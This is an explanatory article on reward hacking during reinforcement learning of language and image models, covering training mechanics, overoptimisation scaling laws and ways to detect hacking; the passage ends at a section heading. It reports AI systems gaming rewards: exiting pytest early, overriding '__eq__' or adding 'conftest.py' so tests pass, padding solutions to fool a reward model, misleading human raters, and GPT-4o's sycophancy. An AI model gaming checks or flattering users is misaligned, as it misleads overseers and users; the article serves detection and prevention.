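# Detecting and preventing reward hacking during reinforcement learning training of generative models

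## How reinforcement learning trains a generative model, and what reward hacking is

Reward hacking occurs when a model trained with reinforcement learning earns a high score without doing what its developers meant the score to encourage. It happens in both language models and image generators. These models first learn to imitate large collections of text or pictures, which is called pre-training. Chatbots then learn from examples of good answers in a second stage called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Because the score only approximates what the developers want, it may keep rising after enough training while the outputs stop improving or get worse. Developers who notice in time can end the run early (early stopping) and go back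 to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in the run. They can also change the reward or the run itself.

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning comes from older work on games and robots. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it gives a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The *reference policy* is the same model before reinforcement learning. A *rollout* is one output sampled from the policy, or one whole attempt at a longer task. Training maximises the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the developers want, and it is usually difficult or impossible to measure.

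### One training step

Take a batch of mathematics problems. For each problem the current policy writes a group of answers, with enough randomness in the sampling that the answers differ. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), used 64 answers per problem. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the algorithm converts the numbers into *advantages*:

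advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group has sixteen answers, of which four score 1 and twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of the four gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the twelve gets −0.58. The update then changes the model's weights so that the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the four answers become slightly more probable in their context, and those in the twelve slightly less. The updated model answers the next batch, and a run repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

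This calculation uses only the scores, so an answer that scores 1 for a bad reason gets the same advantage as one that scores 1 for a good reason. If all sixteen answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and that group's rewards do not change the policy.

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains a second network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect, and measures each rollout against that estimate instead of against other answers in a group. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* dropped it to save memory and computation. Both algorithms compute the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability under the policy that generated the rollout, and they clip this ratio. With a clipping parameter of 0.2, the objective stops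 increasing once a favoured token's probability passes 1.2 times its old value. Without some such constraint, the updates become far too large. The clip limits each update separately, so many small updates in the same direction can still add up to a large change in the policy.

In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy generates n outputs for a prompt, and the scoring procedure selects the one with the highest score. Researchers use it as a simple comparison case because it involves no training and the pressure on the proxy reward depends only on n. Reward hacking is still possible, because a larger n gives more chances for an output with an undeserved high score to rank first.

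### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The usual measure of drift from the reference policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy P and a reference policy Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a prompt that allows only two outputs, "yes" and "no", and a reference policy that gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16, which makes 0.37 nats. Now suppose that the reference policy gave "yes" only 0.01 and training raised it to 0.5. The rise in probability is not much bigger than before (0.49 against 0.4), yet the divergence is 1.61 nats. KL grows fastest when the policy moves towards outputs that the reference policy hardly ever produced.

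Computing the divergence exactly would require summing over every possible essay, which is infeasible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers instead estimate it from rollouts. They take the log-probability of each rollout under the policy, subtract its log-probability under the reference policy, and average the differences. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this estimate from the reward or, in GRPO, directly from the training objective.

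For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the reference policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n if no scores tie. This is because the best of n samples has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the reference policy's lowest-scoring output to 1 for its highest. Best-of-16 is therefore 1.84 nats from the reference policy. Lambert notes that training with PPO usually moves the policy much further.

### Where the proxy reward comes from

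A *reward model* is a network that scores outputs to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. Human labellers compare pairs of outputs, and training fits the network so that the probability of preferring output A to output B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Each score is a single number, although judgements vary between people and situations. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points to an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as features that were associated with approval in the labellers' comparisons and that a policy can produce more easily than a better answer. The scores also become unreliable on outputs unlike any in the comparison data, and prolonged training tends to lead to such outputs. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a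 quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

Automatic checks, such as unit tests and answer keys, can also be exploited because they cover only what somebody wrote into them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models on coding tasks scored with pytest, a Python testing tool, and left three loopholes. A program can call `sys.exit` to end the test run before any test fails. It can redefine `__eq__`, the method that decides whether two objects are equal, so that its output counts as equal to whatever the test expects. Or it can supply a `conftest.py` file, which pytest loads automatically and which can change how the tests run. Even without such loopholes, a check that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a proof that reaches the right number.

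The remaining common source of reward is a *judging model*, a language model that reads each output and grades it, often against a written rubric. This is inexpensive and works on open-ended tasks, but the grades reflect the judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) produced hacking through two such biases, one towards certain wording and one towards answers containing self-praise. In both cases, the judge's scores kept rising after a certain training step while a clean reward fell or levelled off.

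### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward. A training run has entered *overoptimisation* when the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Some definitions of reward hacking are narrower. The 2022 formal definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues requires the expected true reward to fall, so a model that pads its answers without lowering their quality would not count as reward hacking. The wider definition is more useful for monitoring because a developer can recognise padding before anyone has measured a fall in true reward.

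The usual explanation for reward hacking is a flawed reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that the deeper cause is that the updates drift away from the model's own course of learning, into directions that raise the proxy reward without improving performance on the task. The two explanations are related, because such directions exist only if the proxy reward diverges from task performance in some cases.

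Overfitting can look like reward hacking. An overfitted model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. In overoptimisation, Lambert points out, the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy is the wrong measure. This suggests testing the policy on new prompts with the same proxy reward. An overfitted policy should score worse on them than on its training prompts, while a hacking policy should score about as well, because a trick that works on the scoring procedure seldom depends on the prompt. The two problems can overlap when a reward model overfits its own comparison data and the policy exploits the resulting errors.

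In an unstable run, the optimisation breaks down, for example because of a bug or a learning rate set too high. Lambert treats a very large KL divergence as a possible sign of this, along with a drop of 10 to 20 points on tests that this kind of training normally hardly changes, such as broad tests of knowledge. Repeated text and sudden changes of language are weak evidence of instability, because overoptimised models produce them too. The proxy reward is a better guide, because it is high in a hacking run but usually falls along with everything else when the optimisation breaks down.

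A model may also have reached the limit of its ability, in which case proxy and true reward both level off. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that reinforcement learning brings genuine gains only where pre-training has left room for improvement. The paper also examines whether training creates the failures or merely leaves old weaknesses in place. In its experiments, which started from one fine-tuned model, the automated reward rose while correctness, checked separately, got worse. Under several reward designs, hacked outputs made up a larger share of the cases where training had raised the reward than of all cases. This is hard to explain if training simply failed to repair an existing weakness.

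### A perfect reward and almost no correct answers

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) encountered reward hacking while trying to do without answer keys. They had a language model judge each step of many mathematical solutions several times, took the majority verdict for each step, and trained reward models on the results. These reward models are also language models, which read a problem and a solution and finish with a yes or no on whether the solution is correct. A yes gave the policy a reward of 1, and a no gave it 0. The policy, the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was trained with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with sixteen rollouts per problem and a light KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001, where *DeepSeekMath* had used 0.04).

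When the reward model's judgment alone set the reward, the runs failed completely. With the two reward models that judged solutions step by step, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME) fell to near zero. With a third reward model, which gave only a final verdict, training went smoothly until step 400 and then collapsed.

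One problem was to find how many minutes a woman's outing takes at a certain speed if she walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. The correct answer is 204. The policy worked out her original walking speed, 2.5 kilometres per hour, and gave that as its answer. It then correctly solved an unrelated exercise, multiplying a small matrix by −½, and did the same exercise again. The reward model gave the whole text a score of 1.0.

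The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why such a trick spreads so quickly. If one rollout in a group of sixteen finds it and scores 1.0 while the other fifteen score 0, its advantage is about +3.9 and theirs is about −0.26. Once all sixteen use the trick, they all score 1.0 and every advantage is zero, so the reward can no longer move the policy back toward solving the original problem.

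Rahman and colleagues closed the loophole by rewarding an output only if it had exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result and nothing after the answer. With this rule, training with their best reward model, one of the two that had failed within 100 steps, raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training against the true answers. The reward model was therefore good apart from this flaw, which had been enough to ruin the earlier run.

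Other reward formulas could also be exploited. When 40% of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the policy split easy arithmetic into smaller and smaller pieces, and a problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. When the formula divided the reward by the number of steps, the policy packed solutions into a single step. The team also tried rewarding agreement with the most common of sixteen answers. This worked about as well as training on the true answers for about 150 training steps, but then the policy began giving identical wrong answers.

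### What the developer sees during a run

Each training step already computes the proxy reward for the update, so obtaining it takes no extra work. Rahman and colleagues could compare it with real accuracy because competition problems have known answers. Most chatbot requests have no answer key, so each new measurement of the true reward requires human judges or a separate evaluation.

Evaluation is slow even when it is automatic. Lambert quotes the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, who trained for 36 hours in one fine-tuning stage and then spent about 12 more evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. Evaluation is also noisy. Repeated runs of the same models on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, had a standard deviation of 1.48 points, so a one-point drop between two checkpoints may mean nothing. An outside evaluator can also share the bias that the policy exploited.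 *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that some hacked models lost very little on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, and suggests that their tricks also worked on that grader.

A developer can also miss reward hacking by testing the policy too rarely. In *ScalePRM*, two of the three reward models were giving perfect scores within 100 steps, so a developer who tested every 100 steps could have missed the whole decline.

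## How true quality rises and then falls as the reward is optimised

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes many measurements of the true reward, far more than human labellers could supply at a reasonable price. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labellers with a large reward model. They defined its score as the true reward, so they could measure the true reward of any policy at any stage of optimisation. Researchers call such a model a gold reward model, and its score the *gold reward*.

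### The experiment with a gold reward model

The gold model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, by marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held out a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once by best-of-n sampling and once by reinforcement learning with PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty. In the results, zero is the reference policy's average score, and one unit of gold reward is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

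With both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing among ten answers picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred answers it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Reading a few outputs therefore gives little idea of whether a run has passed its peak gold reward.

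### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. In PPO runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. This makes d roughly proportional to training time, so a curve over d has about the same shape as a curve over the run. The gain in gold reward fitted these formulas:

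best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy and the method. α governs how quickly the gold reward rises, and β governs how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats from the reference policy, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

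The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its top at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point α − β ln d* equals β, so the height of the peak is βd*.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold reward peaks at 3.1 when d = 10.3 (about 106 nats). It returns to zero at e times that distance, when d = 28 (about 786 nats). A policy trained that far would score no better on the gold reward than the model did before reinforcement learning.

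Since the ratio α/β is in an exponent, small changes in it move the peak a long way. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 106 nats to about 403, with a height of 5.0. A developer who found the peak in one run should not expect it in the same place after changing the reward model. But the curve is fairly flat near the peak, so a policy at half or twice the peak's KL divergence keeps more than 90% of the gain.

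The reinforcement learning formula fails near d = 0 because −β ln d grows without limit as d shrinks, making the curve infinitely steep at the start. Gao and colleagues tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which gives a finite starting slope but predicted the later part of the curve much worse. They also tried a power of d, but the best fits had very small exponents, which produce almost the same curve as the logarithm and require an extra constant.

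They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. This reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted it badly. Fitting α and β requires gold scores, so a developer cannot use the laws to calculate the peak from the proxy curve alone.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. They studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and two related methods, all of which train the policy directly on preference comparisons. The task was summarising Reddit posts, and they measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to a human one, instead of using a gold reward. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the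 shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm.

The two scores also separated in the PPO experiments in *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025), which compared several reward models. With the baseline models, the gold scores began to fall early in training while the proxy scores kept rising.

The pattern also appears with judging models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a 4B policy was trained against a 4B judge that had been specially trained for the task and reasoned before giving its verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while a separate gold rating fell from 803 to 502. A policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge never exceeded a gold rating of 542, but it was ahead at step 460 because the first policy had fallen so far.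 The paper does not treat the drop as proof that people would have found the outputs worse.

### What moves the peak

In Gao's reinforcement learning runs, the peak was further out and higher with larger reward models. As the reward model grew, α stayed nearly constant and β fell smoothly. This raised α/β, which accounts for both changes in the peak through the formula for d*. Because the trend is smooth, results from a few small reward models can be used to forecast those for a larger one.

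More comparison data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Above that, every size improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over a dataset gave no better gold score than one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better one. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are about equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that error through size or through data. If so, a developer could use held-out error to estimate roughly how robust a reward model is before the run begins.

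Policy size had little effect on where gold reward peaked. Gao and colleagues compared 1.2B and 6B policies against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's faults sooner. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by present standards.

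Rafailov and colleagues did find an effect of model size. Their 1B model overoptimised almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to it. This need not conflict with Gao's results, because in DPO the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward model. Enlarging the policy therefore also enlarges the reward model, and Gao's experiments show that a larger reward model delays the peak.

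Gao's results all come from one family of models and one kind of task, with mostly default PPO settings. The gold reward is itself a network's output and may share faults with the proxies. Gao and colleagues also warn that the scaling laws may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

A best-of-60,000 policy has a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and before that reward begins to fall. The divergence of best-of-n grows slowly, roughly as ln n, while PPO's updates accumulate from step to step.

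A policy can change its phrasing in ways that raise the KL divergence but affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. A small change in the right place can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. A KL divergence of 10 nats may therefore be past the peak in gold reward for one method and well before it for another. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for following a single method but should not be used to compare methods. The proxy reward was a better common scale because the gold curves of the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against it, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

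The KL divergence reported for best-of-n can also be too high. Gao and colleagues calculated it with the usual formula, but Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that in general this formula gives an upper limit, because scores can tie. If the reference policy answers a prompt "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the proxy prefers "yes", the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. But a policy that always answers "yes" is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy, and further sampling cannot increase that. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives constructed examples in which the true divergence levels off until n is large enough for the next rare, high-scoring output to appear, while the formula's value rises steadily. The difference matters most for short answers, since long ones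 seldom repeat.

### Why noise alone does not make quality fall

The gold reward may fall because the proxy is noisy. Suppose the proxy score of each output is its gold score plus a random error unrelated to quality. Choosing the output with the highest proxy score then favours good outputs, but it also favours outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

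If the gold scores and the errors both follow normal distributions, the expected result is simple:

gain in gold reward = gain in proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

When the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. More noise makes this fraction smaller but never negative. The gold reward is therefore always lower than the proxy reward suggests, but it still rises as the proxy reward rises.

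The returns diminish because the proxy reward itself becomes harder to raise. With equal variances, best-of-10 sampling improves the gold reward by 1.09 standard deviations on average, best-of-100 by 1.77 and best-of-1,000 by 2.29. Mroueh proves that if the rewards of the reference policy's outputs have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy at a KL divergence of K from the reference policy can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). Doubling the largest possible gain therefore takes four times the divergence, whatever the training algorithm.

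Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, are an exception. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors have much heavier tails than the true quality, almost all of the highest proxy scores go to outputs with enormous errors. Those outputs are only average in quality, so under strong selection the true reward loses its earlier gain and falls back to the reference policy's level.

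Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. In the most realistic test, they used a 7B reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for short texts with exceptional scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the reference policy and would gain only about 0.03 points of reward. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails, but they think the fall in Gao's experiment more likely happened because the errors were related to quality: the outputs that the proxy overrated most were bad for the same reason that it overrated them.

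Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparison data. A reward model trained on this data may score only length. Optimisation then makes the answers longer than any in the data, and at some point more words make an answer worse while the proxy score still rises. Unlike random noise, these errors all push in one direction, and they grow as the policy moves away from the comparison data. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to account for most of the β term in their laws, and noise to account for the part of the proxy's rise that α leaves out. They did not measure the two separately, but the fall in β for larger reward models fits the explanation if larger models stay accurate further from their training data.

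Anyone thinking of ending a run needs to know whether true quality can recover once it starts to fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that, for best-of-n and related methods, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as n grows. They state it for any bounded true reward, but the expected reward can turn more than once. For example, if the reference policy's outputs are ranked by proxy score from 0 to 1, the true reward could be 1 for outputs ranked between 0.6 and 0.8 or between 0.998 and 0.999, and 0 for the rest. The expected true reward then rises to 0.30 at n = 3, drops to 0.03 around n = 25 and recovers to 0.25 near n = 700. The theorem does hold where average quality rises and then falls with the proxy score, as in the length example. Even then,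 it gives no guarantee about a training run, because reinforcement learning can produce outputs that the reference policy practically never would.

### How preference data limits the useful KL budget

Gao's coefficients did not vary with the amount of comparison data in any simple way, which left open how far a policy should move for a given dataset. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. For a reward model trained on M comparisons and a policy allowed a KL divergence of K, they find that the attainable gain in true reward grows like

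√(min{ln M, K})

Their argument starts from a simplified world with a large number of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of these answers relevant. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing either the rewards or the prompt. In this world, the gain of any policy over the reference policy is at most

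σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The K in this expression comes from a standard inequality in information theory. For every positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), the same square-root limit that Mroueh derives.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those is no better on average than choosing at random. At most, a policy could pick the best of roughly 2pM answers. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln N), which gives the second limit and its logarithm.

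Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. They spend all M comparisons on a set of about √(2M) answers, which is enough to compare every pair and rank the whole set. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer from a random subset whose size depends on K. Its gain follows the same formula, with √(2M) replacing 2M inside the logarithm. The square root halves the logarithm, so for large budgets the guaranteed gain and the ceiling differ by a factor of at most about √2. With noisy labels, the law has the same form but a different constant.

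The ceiling rises very slowly with data. If p is 0.01 (an invented value), 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, the same limit that a KL budget of 5.3 nats sets. A million comparisons raise the ceiling to 4.5σ and the corresponding budget to 9.9 nats, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about 37%. Aouad and colleagues advise letting the budget K grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget forgoes some of the available improvement, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

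The formula describes a plateau, not a fall. If the proxy were the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, the expected proxy reward and the expected true reward would be equal, so a budget beyond ln(pM) would not help but would do no harm. Further optimisation does harm only if the proxy gives high scores that the data do not justify. Real reward models make such errors systematically, as in the case of answer length.

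Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. Their datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, using best-of-n sampling and *policy tilting*. Tilting multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The result is the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if training worked perfectly.

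For each dataset size they recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of optimisation, and they compared four formulas for how this peak grows with M. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit. With the 0.6B proxy, noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, the results were:

| Growth of the peak gold reward | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. At this size √(ln M) and ln M fitted almost equally well, and with noisy labels ln M was slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). For the two larger proxies √(ln M) fitted best, and with noiseless labels its advantage over ln M was statistically significant. Policy tilting gave nearly the same results as best-of-n. The law also held up even though the rewards were only roughly normally distributed, as it assumes they are. For all four prompts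 that the researchers examined, the gold scores had a longer tail on the low side.

These fits describe the height of the peak, but the advice about K depends on the peak's position, and Aouad and colleagues did not fit how the KL divergence at the peak grows with M. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

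The experiment did not train any policies, because best-of-n and tilting both reweight answers that the reference policy has already produced. Full reinforcement learning runs and human preferences are left to future work. The largest best-of-n policies were only about 8 nats from the reference policy by the usual formula, which is a small distance for PPO. PPO also uses up much of its divergence on changes that do not affect the reward, so a developer should not set the KL limit of a PPO run to ln M nats. The more cautious use of the law is to find the peak for one training method on one dataset, and to expect it to move away from the reference policy only slowly as the dataset grows.

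## Detecting hacking from independent scores and changes in the outputs

A developer cannot use the proxy curve to calculate where true quality peaks, so they have to look for the peak during the run. The proxy reward and the training loss, which every run displays, are of little use for this. The proxy reward rises whether or not the model is hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weaker or a stronger grader. In all four main runs, the training reward was highest at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation of it. But in the two runs with the weaker grader, scores from a panel of better judges had peaked in mid-training.

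The training loss is no better for detecting hacking. In GRPO, the advantages in each group average zero, so the main term of the loss is about zero at the start of every update, whatever the policy is doing. PPO also trains a value model, whose loss falls as it predicts the proxy reward more accurately. This prediction is easy when a hacking policy always scores near the maximum, so the value model's loss can be low while the policy is hacking.

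### The gap between two scores

The most direct way to detect hacking is to score the same outputs again with a measure that plays no part in training. The proxy gap is then

gap = proxy reward − independent score

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the gap between the proxy and independent scores depends on the proxy's units and zero point, so it is meaningful only if both scores share a scale. A reward model's score and a percentage of correct answers do not, so a developer should plot them separately. The paper also suggests subtracting the starting model's gap, because the proxy may already overrate that model. The result measures how much training has added to the gap, but it leaves out any exploit the starting model already used.

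An independent score that falls while the proxy rises is a clearer warning that quality is falling than a growing gap between the two. Random noise in the proxy is enough to widen the gap while the outputs are still improving.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked both scores while training Qwen3 models with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. The reward came from GPT-4o mini, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the policy also answered questions from a separate benchmark, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded those answers. The stronger judge cost at least twenty times as much per token, which made it too expensive to use on every rollout.

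In the medical run with the 8B model, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while GPT-4o mini's had climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to 44. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

Yang and colleagues ignore the size of the gap and look only at whether the curves diverge. A judge that is always ten points too strict lowers its whole curve by ten points but does not make it turn downwards. A bias that depends on the style of the answers could still mislead this test. For example, if the stronger judge penalized long answers, its score would fall as the answers grew, even if readers were happy with them. Yang and colleagues accept that the test cannot rule out such errors, so they also looked at individual criteria and at the answers themselves.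 In almost all the disagreements, GPT-4o mini accepted a criterion that the stronger judge rejected, and answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

A slow decline also takes time to recognise. The medical score fell by about three points over 18 checks, or less than 0.2 points per check, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The science score fell by about one point per check.

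### Choosing the independent score

A held-out benchmark with an answer key takes the fewest resources, because it only requires generating answers. Open-ended benchmarks also need a grader. Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. When they trained with the weaker grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

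That second result may not reflect a real improvement. Three leading models compared answers from the trained model with answers from the same model before reinforcement learning. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the training rubrics, and 76% in HealthBench, goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, so HealthBench probably shared the training reward's bias towards including more. A developer who suspects the rubric should have a strong judge grade some answers without it, because a better judge applying the same rubric will repeat the rubric's errors.

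A second reward model is fast enough to score every rollout, so the developer can get a warning within a few steps. The developer can split the comparison data in half, fitting the training reward model on one half and a monitoring model on the other. Losing half the training data may not matter much. In the simplified setting of Aouad and colleagues, if 1% of answers are relevant to a prompt, going from 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers the ceiling on true reward by only about 5%. The monitoring model is unlikely to share faults that the training reward model picked up by chance from its half of the data, but both will learn any bias in the comparisons, such as a preference for long answers.

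Stronger judges can share errors too, even when they come from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judgments from small open models, with a ρ of 0.21, were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 91–93% of the time, but their ρ was 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

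The most important correlation for detecting hacking is between the training judge and the monitoring judge. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, which supports the common practice of training with a small judge and monitoring with a large one. However, they measured this on ordinary answers. Training selects for answers that the small judge overrates, and the correlation could be higher on those.

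Hossain and colleagues also warn against counting each judge's vote as a separate observation. They drew repeated samples of 100 comparisons and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of answers. In 28% of the samples from one part of their benchmark, the preference was significant when they counted every vote but not when they counted each comparison once. A developer comparing two checkpoints with a panel of judges should therefore average the votes for each prompt before testing the difference.

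Human ratings are usually the slowest and most expensive of these scores, and training can make them less reliable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model was more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. Giving raters more time or an answer key would make their ratings more reliable but more expensive.

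OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of this kind in a released product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The results of automatic evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. However, OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one measure in such trials, so the trial probably shared some of the reward's bias. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and released the update. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

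### Cheap statistics of the outputs

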